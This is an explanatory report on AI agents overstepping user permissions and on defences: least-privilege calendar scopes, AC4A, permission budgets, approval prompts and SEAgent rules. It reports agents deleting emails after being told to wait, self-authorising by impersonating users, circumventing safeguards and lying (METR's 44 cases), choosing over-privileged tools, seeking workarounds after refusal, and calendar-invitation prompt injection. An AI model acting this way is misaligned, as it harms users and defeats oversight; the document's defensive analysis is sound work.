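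Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called these "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only with users' explicit permission. He also said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, which Meta had already addressed. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to other people. If they belonged to other people, Meta had failed to keep its users' data apart.

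Hallucination doesn't explain the Signal messages, because the testers reproduced the access. It wouldn't explain the Airbnb complaint either if Airbnb has a record of the reservation. That complaint rests on one employee's post, which Reuters reviewed but did not report confirming. Meta may be able to check it against Muse's records. According to Mint, the company said in September that Muse keeps an audit trail of its actions and needs permission for sensitive ones such as purchases.

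### Lost and invented instructions

A hallucination can also lead to an unauthorised action. The model receives the user's request as text, along with earlier messages, calendar entries and the results of previous steps. If the model misreads that text, or the software drops part of it, the agent may carry out a request nobody made or exceed a limit the user set.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real email account. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026). The agent started deleting emails anyway and carried on after she told it to stop. She had to run to her computer to halt it.

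An OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails, according to *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026), which attributes the failure to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. The summary apparently left out Yue's instruction to wait.

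This would explain why the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and may have been the first to fill the model's working memory. Dana could have the same problem if she told her agent to leave client meetings alone and then had it sort through two years of calendar entries. Her instruction would be the oldest text in the session, so it would be among the first to be summarised.

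Yue described the incident on X, in a post that had close to ten million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026). The evidence that compaction removed her instruction to wait is less direct. When Yue asked the agent if it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." Her question had just restated the instruction, so the agent could have given that answer even if the original was lost.

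An agent can also supply its own permission. Eastern Eye describes reports of AI systems that in effect authorised their own actions by pretending to be their human operators or imitating a user's writing style. In Dana's case, this might be a line in the session reading "yes, cancel the supplier", which she never wrote. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, collected these public reports from X. They show what people believe they saw, and an outsider usually cannot check the session.

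### What the incident counts measure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has collected incidents of this sort more systematically. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed their most capable internal models to the assessment. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists where the cases came from:

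| Origin | Cases |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

METR selected incidents from public documents and from its own tests in different ways. It had an AI agent search the documents, and kept every individual incident they described in enough detail. It believes that most of these 24 cases happened in real use. In its own tests, it found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and picked the most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

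METR (2026) scores each case for overreach and for deception. Overreach is how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, for example by circumventing safeguards or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to the user.

Of the 44 cases, 25 had elements of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the cases if someone had applied it.

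METR's definition requires an agent to exceed its instructions "knowingly", so the collection covers only part of the problem. If Yue's instruction disappeared during compaction, her agent did not knowingly exceed it, and her case would not qualify. Nor would that of an agent that misreads a date and cancels the wrong appointment.

The 44 cases also don't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody counted the sessions in which one could have occurred. The rate would be about one in 2,300 if the cases came from 100,000 sessions, but about one in 2.3 million if they came from 100 million. The cases can't be used to rank developers either, because almost half came from Anthropic's system cards, and that share may reflect how much the company publishes rather than how its models behave. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to report or notice.

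Larger collections have the same gap. The Loss of Control Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 when Eastern Eye reported on it, including over 300 in July, nearly twice as many as in June. The number of reports in any month is roughly the product of three quantities:

reports = sessions × share that go wrong × share of those that someone notices and posts

The July figure could have doubled because more people were using agents, because the agents behaved worse, or because that month's news about agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face made people more willing to post about incidents. The Observatory thinks its figures are probably too low, because someone has to notice an incident, see that it matters and post it on X. Most of this year's reports came from software developers, who may watch their agents more closely than people who use agents to book appointments.

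Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* covers 3,607 user reports from public posts, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. The classifier labelled 1,566 reports as overeagerness, 237 as unauthorised access and 49 as misuse of credentials. About 79% were rated as negligible or minor harm and 3.4% as severe. The site describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events". The counts suggest that people who post publicly about such problems complain much more often about agents doing too much than about agents gaining unauthorised access.

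SmarterArticles presents the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured as a sign that agents overstep about one time in five, but the researchers built their tasks around overstepping, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Estimating that would require a random sample of real sessions, most of them uneventful, and someone to compare each with what the user had asked for. The companies that run the agents are best placed to do this because they hold the records.

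### Unauthorised access, or a fault of design or consent

Meta's answer to Reuters suggests an objection that applies beyond Muse. The argument is that the users granted the permissions and the agents worked within them, so any problem was a product fault or a misunderstanding about consent. On this view, "unauthorised" should describe only access by intruders.

Someone who gives an agent broad permission cannot call every disappointing result unauthorised. If Dana asks for a table for four and the agent books one for five, it has made a mistake in a booking she asked for. If it books her a weekend away because her calendar looks empty, it has gone beyond her request. Vague requests leave room for dispute. "Clear my Friday" plausibly covers cancelling a lunch, but it is doubtful that it covers cancelling a hospital appointment.

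Consent is a poor defence when the user has set an explicit limit, as Yue did. Her agent was technically able to delete emails, but she had told it to wait. The defence is stronger in the Luma case, because the user had connected the inbox and wanted a result that may have required a login.

Whether Muse exceeded its users' requests depends largely on what they saw during set-up, and the accounts conflict. Google says Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications, but the Meta employee who looked into it said the permission was on by default. Even a user who knowingly agreed might have expected help with alerts, not an agent that reads private messages from an app they never connected. Matt Robb's "always allow" setting caused a similar misunderstanding.

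Apple has changed its permissions in a way that suggests the old ones covered too much. A test version of macOS, released on November 16, separates accessibility access from broader control of the device. The Straits Times reports that the update effectively closed the route Reuters had found. IBTimes UK reports that permissions already granted remain in effect, so the route may stay open for people who set up Muse before the change.

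The argument from design confuses the cause of an incident with its effect. The server fault that exposed Owen's hospital appointment was a programming error, but the access was still unauthorised. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly counts the unauthorised acquisition of resources as a warning sign on its scale for loss of control, alongside deception and the pursuit of a wrongly generalised goal. An incident can therefore count as unauthorised even if the agent's training was at fault.

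The classification can determine who bears the loss. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does. Read literally, they would leave the employee paying for the Airbnb stay. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects the legal questions to depend on how organisations establish authority, attribution and accountability. It was writing about agents that reached external systems during security tests, and it cautions that those tests were not evidence of ordinary use.

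The two cases also need different remedies. A clearer permission screen might have warned the employee whose Signal messages Muse could read, but it would not have helped Yue, who had already told her agent to wait.

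## Access grants and least privilege

Before Dana sees a permission screen, Google or Microsoft has defined the available permissions, and the company behind the agent has chosen which ones to request. Dana can approve or refuse the whole list, and on some screens she can untick individual items.

### From the consent screen to the calendar

The connector's developer lists the scopes it requests in its code, and the consent screen shows them to Dana as sentences. Microsoft describes the permissions she grants as "baked right into" the access token. The calendar server can check a request against those permissions, but it has no information about what Dana asked the agent to do.

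The provider also sets how long the access token lasts. To continue after it expires, the agent needs a separate permission that lets the application obtain a refresh token. Microsoft calls this permission `offline_access` and, according to *Permissions*, a set-up guide for a calendar integration, describes it to users as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". Cronofy, which connects other companies' software to calendars, requests it because its service would otherwise fail when the first token expired. Dana's agent would need it to rearrange her week overnight, but not to book one meeting while she waits.

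Developers often request more access than their product uses. Google warns users on its consent screen that Cronofy will be able to permanently delete calendars. Cronofy explains that it needs the full-access scope to create calendars and set an event's web address, and that this scope also allows deletion. Cronofy has no code that can delete a calendar, but someone who stole the token could use it to do so.

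Ready-made connectors can pass excessive permissions on to everyone who builds with them. Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards* lists full access as required to create a single event. CData recommends the scope `calendar.events` for read-only access in its Python connector, but Google describes that scope as permission to view and edit events, so developers who followed the recommendation would ask users for more access than they need.

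### Google's scopes and Microsoft's permissions

Google and Microsoft both tell developers to request as little access as possible. Google says users are more willing to approve limited, clearly described scopes, and Microsoft warns that excessive requests may deter people. The table compares Google's main scopes, as described in *CalendarScopes* and Google's developer guide, with Microsoft's permissions for acting on behalf of one user.

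| Access | Google Calendar | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Free and busy times only | `calendar.freebusy` | No exact equivalent; `Calendars.ReadBasic` is the nearest |
| Read events | `calendar.events.readonly` | `Calendars.Read`, or `Calendars.Read.Shared` to include shared calendars |
| Change events on the user's own calendars | `calendar.events.owned` | `Calendars.ReadWrite` |
| Change events on shared calendars too | `calendar.events` | `Calendars.ReadWrite.Shared` |
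| Edit, share and permanently delete whole calendars | `calendar` | No separate permission |

Microsoft's basic permission reveals more than Google's free/busy scope. *Calendars.ReadBasic.All*, a reference page for the organisation-wide version, lists the event's body, attachments and extensions as examples of what the permission excludes. It does not list the title, which may be the most private part of an event if it reads, for example, "Oncology follow-up".

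An agent's read permission also affects which hidden instructions can reach it. An agent that can't read event descriptions would not see instructions placed there, as Miggo's were, but it could still see instructions in event titles, where Nassi and colleagues put theirs. An agent that receives only busy times sees neither.

The distinction between owned and shared calendars matters most to people who manage someone else's calendar. *Calendars.Read.Shared* covers every calendar the user can access, including those they manage as a delegate. If a director's assistant approves this permission for an agent, the agent can read the director's calendar as well. Neither provider offers a general permission that lets an agent add events but not delete them.

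### One user's calendar or everyone's

All the permissions in the table are delegated, which means the agent acts for a signed-in user and can do no more than that user could. Application access works without a signed-in user. An administrator approves it in advance, usually for software that runs in the background, and it can cover every calendar in the organisation.

Microsoft uses some of the same names for delegated and application permissions. `Calendars.ReadWrite`, for example, is the name of both an application permission and the delegated permission Dana's agent would need. An administrator who looked only at the name could grant access to a thousand calendars when they meant to grant access to one.

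Booking products differ in whether they request delegated or application permissions. Jicoo's *Microsoft 365 Permissions Required for Calendar Integration* states that the product requests only delegated permissions. The Outlook integration of Ungerboeck, which makes event-management software, uses application access without a signed-in user. Its approval screen also lists permission to read user profiles, which the integration does not use and an administrator can remove.

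A service that manages 200 meeting rooms has a good reason to use application access, which works without a signed-in user. Giving a personal agent application access makes the confused deputy problem much worse, because an outsider who steers the agent through Dana's invitation could also reach her colleagues' calendars.

Administrators can restrict delegated access by stopping employees from approving new apps themselves. Microsoft requires an administrator's consent for some highly privileged permissions even when employees can approve other apps. Administrators can also restrict application access to named mailboxes, even if the app's permission nominally covers all of them. Google Workspace administrators can block an app from Calendar data or limit an organisation-wide grant to particular scopes. Access that covers many people can still reveal little about each of them. Cronofy, for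 example, offers an organisation-wide Google connection that reads only free and busy times.

### What Dana's request needs

Dana's agent has to perform three operations:

1. Find out when Dana is busy on Thursday.
2. Find out when Owen is busy on Thursday.
3. Create one event and invite Owen to it.

On Google Calendar, the free/busy scope covers the first two. The obvious choice for the third is `calendar.events.owned`, but it also lets the agent read, change and delete every event on the calendars Dana owns. A narrower scope, `calendar.app.created`, limits the agent's changes to calendars it has created, so the agent could put the meeting in its own calendar and invite both Dana and Owen.

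Microsoft offers fewer permissions to choose from. Nylas, which sells developers a common interface to several calendar services, lists `Calendars.Read` as required for a free/busy query. An agent that also creates events would need `Calendars.ReadWrite`, which includes read access.

The next table shows what an intruder could do with three versions of the Google grant by stealing the token or steering the agent.

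| Action | Free/busy and the agent's own calendar | Free/busy and all events Dana owns | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| See when Dana and Owen are busy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send invitations through Dana's account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read titles, guests and notes | Only for events the agent created | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel Dana's supplier call | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change events on calendars colleagues let Dana edit | No | No | Yes |
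| Share or delete Dana's calendars | No | No | Yes |

An intruder with full access can share Dana's calendar with his own account and keep reading it after the token expires. Even the narrowest grant would let him send Owen an invitation with a false meeting link, because inviting Owen is part of what Dana asked for.

Excess privilege is the set of operations that a grant permits but the task does not need. Suppose Dana owns 400 events and asks an agent to find a free hour and book a new one. The scope for owned events lets the agent read, change or delete each existing event, which makes 1,200 possible operations. Her request needs none of them, because busy times are enough to find the hour and the new event is not one of the 400.

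The excess also grows with time. An agent that keeps its access for three months can perform those 1,200 operations throughout, although its task took two minutes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2023 Microsoft analysis of several cloud platforms in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held.

### Permissions for one day

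Neither Google nor Microsoft has a calendar scope limited to one day, one person or one booking. Google comes closest with a scope that covers only the events the user opens, but it is for add-ons, small programs that run inside Google Calendar. GitHub already issues apps tokens that last an hour and work only in named repositories. A calendar provider could in principle offer a similar token for a named day.

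Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, add limits of this kind in a separate layer between the agent and the calendar. For Dana's meeting on Thursday, October 15, it would work as follows:

1. The calendar's developer arranges events in a tree of years, months and days, and defines the possible actions, such as read, write and create.
2. Dana gives the agent permission to read and create events on October 15, 2026.
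3. When the agent calls the calendar, AC4A intercepts the call. A function written by the calendar's developer works out from the dates in the call which permissions it needs.
4. AC4A subtracts the permissions Dana has granted from those the call needs. If anything remains, it blocks the call.

For example, if the agent requests events from October 14 to 16 but has permission only for the 15th, the call fails because the other two days aren't covered. The agent can add the meeting on Thursday but cannot cancel the supplier call, because changing and deleting events require "write" permission, which it doesn't have.

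AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use a browser. A configuration file links parts of a web page to dates and actions, and the software puts a dark box over anything the agent may not use. Parts of the page that the file doesn't list stay visible. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's involvement, but such a file can stop working when the website changes. They consider maintaining these files the most significant practical limitation.

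The evaluation consists of two case studies, a noughts-and-crosses game and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June 2026 could not read July or add an event on June 29. It could look at flights but could not book one until the user approved that flight, and it could not read the credit card. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves and report no rates for completed tasks or blocked attacks. The studies therefore show that the mechanism can enforce a permission, but not how often it would interfere with a real user's tasks.

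AC4A also cannot ensure that a permitted action is the right one. The agent could book Dana's meeting on the correct day but at the wrong hour. Permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent given write access to change one Thursday event could later delete another.

Recurring events can let an agent see or change dates outside its grant. An agent with access only to this week may learn about next week from the word "weekly" in an event. If it edits the whole series from Thursday's entry, it also changes events on other dates. AC4A would block that edit only if the developer's function recognised that the call needed access to those dates too.

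A limit on guests would probably be harder to express than a limit on dates. Sharma and Grossman say that a rule such as "checkout only under $200" would currently need its own branch in the tree, and a rule about one guest seems to need one too. They have also built a mode, called YOLO, in which a language model grants whatever permission the agent lacks. They say this mode offers no security beyond keeping a log.

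### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

An access grant often lets an agent choose between a narrow tool and a broad one. For example, the agent could find out when a person is free by querying their calendar or by searching their whole workspace, including email and files.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents choose between lower- and higher-privilege tools in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three tools of each kind, and any of the six could complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. An agent had five turns and failed if it used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

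Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Failure rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download.

Most of these failures were reactions to errors. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only five scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, for a total of 9.7%. The 30% figure therefore describes agents facing tool errors and would overstate how often they choose excessive access when their tools work. But booking sites do time out, and the pattern resembles the behaviour of the agents that treated an obstacle as something to get round.

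Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two models. Both became far less willing to do harm, but the share of scenarios with over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes sense, because a broad search of Dana's workspace is not a harmful request. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, but Qwen3-8B still made them in 27.0% of scenarios.

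### Elastic least privilege

The 2026 proposal by Parkinson and colleagues would make broad access temporary and show the agent how much of its budget that access uses. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. A separate service called the issuer grants each extra permission as a lease that expires. Leases draw on a budget that refills over time, and the agent can save some of it by returning a permission early. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all permissions above the baseline.

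The cost per minute is

*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

where each *w* is the power of one permission, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of three things: text from outsiders, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. It is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The issuer refuses the third at any price.

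Dana's meeting shows how this might work. Busy times are sensitive data, and creating an event sends information out, so holding permission to do both uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that finishes in two minutes and returns both permissions uses 24 units. Keeping them for 20 minutes, the longest suggested lease for writing, would use 240.

If the agent instead read every event in full, it would take in both private meetings and text from outsiders, and the issuer would then refuse to let it create an event. This would block an attack like Miggo's, but also a great deal of legitimate scheduling, since calendar agents are meant to read and answer invitations. The restriction lasts for the whole session because the text stays in the model's context after the permission to read it ends. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest exceptions approved by the owner,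 or passing cleaned-up information to a separate session. An agent that reads only busy times avoids this problem.

The limits hold only if all of the agent's access passes through the issuer. A token left in a file, like the one the PocketOS agent found, would bypass the budget. The proposal has no working implementation yet. It includes a short illustrative simulation, with numbers chosen for clarity, and leaves open whether agents would take the costs into account.

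Soon afterwards, the same researchers and another colleague tested part of that question in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026). They reran the 544 scenarios on eight models, labelling each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but without a budget or enforcement. They also tried instructing the models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The table gives the share of scenarios that four of the models completed without any higher-privilege tool.

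| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The labels looked more effective by the measure Yang and colleagues used, with the failure rate of Qwen3.5-397B falling from 38.4% to 19.1%. In many of those runs, however, the agent tried each of the three lower-privilege tools once and then turned to a powerful one. The measure stops counting once the agent has tried all three, even though a second attempt with any of them would have succeeded. Labels about response time, added as a control, did not reduce failures in any model, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege.

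Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overstepped, but without the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, received three errors and reported the failure. A user would probably prefer this to a deleted calendar, but would probably rather the model tried again before giving up. Newer models have since replaced several of the models tested in both experiments and may behave differently.

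### Stolen tokens

A token's breadth and lifetime matter even more once someone has stolen it. In August 2025 Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers had obtained OAuth tokens from Drift, a website chat product that companies connect to their sales systems. From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used the tokens to export data from many customers' Salesforce databases, and searched it for passwords and other keys. Google later said they had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, cancelled the tokens on August 20.

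The attackers did not need the customers' passwords. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, would not have stopped them, because users complete that step when they first connect the application. Google's description of the attack concerns sales records and email, but a calendar token works the same way.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a copied access token. If a token lasts an hour and the thief copies it at a random moment, it has half an hour left on average. To watch a calendar continuously for ten days, the thief would have to steal about 240 tokens. Stealing a single refresh token might be enough, because it can be used to obtain new access tokens.

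But half an hour is enough time to download a calendar. Short token lifetimes protect Dana's future meetings better than her past ones. They don't stop an outsider who steers the agent, because the agent has a fresh token whenever it works.

Binding a token to one application makes the copy itself less useful. An ordinary access token works for whoever presents it, like cash. OAuth ties refresh tokens to the application that received them, but a thief who breaks into the application's servers may find its credentials next to the tokens. A newer IETF standard called DPoP goes further:

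1. The application creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one of them private.
2. The provider ties the token to the other key.
3. The application signs each request with its private key, and the calendar server checks the signature.

If an access token is bound to a private key, a copied token fails without that key. This protection requires the calendar provider to support key-bound tokens and the key to be stored where a thief cannot copy it, such as in a security chip. An intruder who controls the application's server could still use it to sign requests for as long as they have control.

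### The cost of a narrow grant

A grant can also be too small. If it leaves out operations the task needs (*N* ∖ *G*), the task fails or the agent has to make further requests to the user. In the forum thread *Scope issue Calendar API*, a developer describes choosing almost exactly the narrow scopes that suit Dana's task, so that an app could read busy times and write to its own calendar. When the app tried to list the calendars, Google's server returned an error about insufficient permission. The developer also found that Google's PHP library had ready-made names only for the broader scopes. This is one person's report, and a set-up mistake may have caused the error, but requesting full access would have been an easy workaround.

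Developers who respond to user complaints will tend to request too much access for an agent. Users complain when an agent fails because it has too little access, but excess access causes no visible problem until somebody misuses it.

A follow-up request may need different permissions from the first. Suppose Dana has an agent book her Thursday meeting and then writes, "Now move Friday's lunch." Christodorescu and colleagues point out that clearing the agent's working memory before working out the new permissions is secure, but the agent then loses what it had learned. Dana might have to explain again which lunch she means.

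Separating read access from write access reduces the number of requests a user has to approve. If Dana gives her agent 30 calendar tasks a week, and 24 of them only require it to know when people are free, approving access for each task would mean 30 requests. Giving the agent standing access to busy times, and temporary access for each change, would reduce that to six. A thief who stole the standing token would learn when she was busy, which is a loss of privacy, but could not read the details of a meeting or cancel it.

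Six requests a week are few enough to read, though Dana would still have to notice when one of them was wrong.

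## Checking each action before it takes effect

Suppose Dana asks her agent to cancel Friday's lunch, and it cancels Friday's hospital appointment instead. Both cancellations use the same operation and permission, and the calls differ only in the event ID. A scope can't allow one and block the other, because the provider defined it long before Dana made her request. To catch the mistake, software has to examine the call itself before it reaches the calendar server.

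Such a check usually runs as follows:

1. The model proposes a call, such as "delete event 4127". It has no means of carrying out the call itself.
2. A component outside the model holds the call. It examines the operation, the arguments (here, the event number) and, in some designs, where each argument came from.
3. The component allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.
4. If the call passes, the component sends it to the calendar server with Dana's token.

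The component that checks each action has to be outside the model, because instructions that mislead the model about an action can also mislead it about whether the action is safe. AC4A checks calls against permissions for particular dates before they take effect. Other designs rely on the user's judgement, on fixed rules about how data may move between tools, or on a plan made before the agent reads any outside text.

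### Which actions need approval

A prompt for every action would leave Dana doing much of the agent's work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a compromise called an approval gate. Software first refuses anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows low-risk actions automatically, and sends whatever remains to a person. It sorts actions by whether the user can undo them and how much damage they could do. For a calendar agent, the sorting might look like this:

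| Action | Can the user undo it? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Look up busy times | No, but it reveals little | Allow |
| Add a private event to the user's own calendar | Yes | Allow |
| Invite someone the user named | Partly, since the guest has seen the text | Allow |
| Invite anyone else | Partly, for the same reason | Ask |
| Cancel a meeting with guests | Partly, since guests may have made other plans | Ask |
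| Cancel a medical appointment | Often not, because another patient may take the slot | Ask |
| Make a non-refundable booking | No | Ask |
| Share the whole calendar with an outsider | No, because the outsider may have copied it | Refuse |

A prompt also has to give the user enough information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus as examples of asking for permission without giving context. Prompts can also be too technical. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A calendar equivalent would be "Delete event 4127?", which doesn't tell the user which event would be deleted.

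A better prompt for Dana would be "Cancel 'Cardiology follow-up', Friday 10:00? The clinic may give your slot to someone else." For a meeting, she would also need to see the guests and whether the change affects the whole series. For a booking, she would need the price and the cancellation terms. The software should take these details from the calendar or booking record, because a model that has confused two events may also describe the wrong one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action and give stronger warnings when it is hard to reverse.

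The wording of an approval prompt can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose an outsider's invitation steers Dana's agent into copying her week of meetings into a new event on Thursday. If the prompt shows only "Create event on Thursday?", she will probably approve, because she asked for one. She has good reason to refuse if it also shows a description full of her private meetings and a guest she doesn't know. The prompt stops the attack only if it displays the field the outsider is misusing and Dana reads it.

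Refusing one action may not stop the agent either. According to the practitioners' study, agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies permission. If Dana refuses to let the agent delete the supplier call, it might move the call to next month instead. The component would need to apply her refusal to any action that takes the call out of its scheduled slot, not just to deletion.

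### How people answer permission requests

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary future personal assistant. The assistant requested data for tasks such as banking or planning a trip. For each item, participants chose whether to share it, and whether the assistant should always follow that choice or ask again next time.

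Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that about 95% of participants granted automatic sharing at least once. This might be sensible for some data, such as a person's taste in music. It is more worrying that about 90% shared information the task didn't need in at least some scenarios. When the assistant began asking for unnecessary data, the proportion choosing "always" fell only from about 83% to 74%.

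People also refused too much, withholding Social Security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that might require them. Their answers depended heavily on the subject: 56% chose automatic sharing for entertainment and 22% for finance, so a single setting for all of an agent's work would suit few of them. However, the participants had nothing real to lose, and the study covered access to data, so it doesn't show how readily they would let an agent cancel a meeting.

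Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict each person's answers, so that software could decide without interrupting them. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when it made only high-confidence predictions. If the 85.1% figure held for the six calendar changes Dana requests each week, the software would get about one a week wrong on average.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. This doesn't prove that they click without reading, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most are probably safe and routine.

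A test with dangerous commands gives a better idea of how carefully people read. According to the software vendor Hyrax's account of the test, people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because the results supported the decision to replace most prompts with automated review. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain without fatigue, and the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts.

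Some users turn the prompts off. New users of Claude Code automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026. In the analysis of damaged files, 80 of the 290 reports involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically.

Users might pay more attention to approval prompts if there were fewer of them. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, and infers that users read plans carefully. Some of those rejections may be requests for a different approach. Even so, Dana could reasonably approve "cancel lunch, move the supplier call to Monday and book Owen at two" as one plan, provided the software then stops the agent from departing from it.

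Giving the agent a space where mistakes do little harm can also reduce prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic found that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, cut prompts by 84%. Similarly, an agent could create a separate calendar and arrange tentative events there without asking, as long as it sent no invitations.

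### Matt Robb's "always allow"

A user can approve an agent's actions without realising it. Meta, for example, attributed Muse's disclosure of Matt Robb's address to an "always allow" permission. Muse had also accepted the buyer's $600 offer for the keyboard, Mint reports, and the buyer turned up outside Robb's house late at night. According to KSL, Robb had entered the address himself in a template for replies to prospective buyers.

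The case became public through Robb's posts. Meta maintained that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, but said it would make the permission prompt clearer. For another item, Muse appeared to suggest that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged to the Associated Press that there had been an error over the price, but did not explain it.

One approval covered actions with different consequences. Telling a buyer whether the keyboard is wireless does no harm, but Robb can't take back his address once a stranger has it. "Always" could have applied only to questions about the item, with a separate prompt before accepting an offer or revealing where he lives. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an earlier review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission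 set in advance may not fit a later situation.

Software can enforce the minimum price without a prompt, by comparing each offer with it and refusing any that is lower. This check doesn't depend on the model to apply the minimum or on Robb to notice a low offer.

### Fixed rules about where data may go

A price limit applies to one argument of one call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that also depend on what the agent read beforehand. Its framework, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which central rules that the agent cannot change apply to every action.

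The developer first labels each tool by whether it works on local, external or physical things, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Two further labels record whether the data the tool returns is personal and whether it comes from a trusted source or is "unfiltered". Each rule then forbids a certain sequence of tool calls. The main rule against indirect prompt injection blocks any write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has read unfiltered external content.

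Suppose the developer labels Dana's tool for reading events as external and unfiltered, and the tool for creating events as moderately sensitive. The attack through the outsider's invitation would then proceed as follows:

1. Dana asks for an hour with Owen. SEAgent starts a graph with a link from Dana to the agent.
2. The agent reads Thursday's events, including the outsider's text. SEAgent adds the reading tool to the graph and a link from it back to the agent.
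3. The model follows the hidden instructions and proposes an event containing Dana's private meetings.
4. SEAgent finds a route from the reading tool through the agent to the creating tool. The labels match the rule, so it refuses the call.

The rule blocks the attack, but it also blocks Dana's request, because the event she wanted would follow the same route. The developer could label the calendar as trusted or event creation as low in sensitivity, but either change would also let the outsider's event through. SEAgent's second rule against injection wouldn't stop that event, because that rule covers highly sensitive personal data leaving by email, and SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule.

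The developer could instead change "refuse" to "ask". SEAgent would then show Dana the route and the reason for the rule, and let her block the call, allow it once or choose "Always allow this pattern". The last option adds a permanent exception for that route that takes priority over the other rules. If Dana chose it for Owen's meeting, the same exception could let through a call prompted by the next invitation with hidden instructions, much as Robb's "always allow" covered more than he intended.

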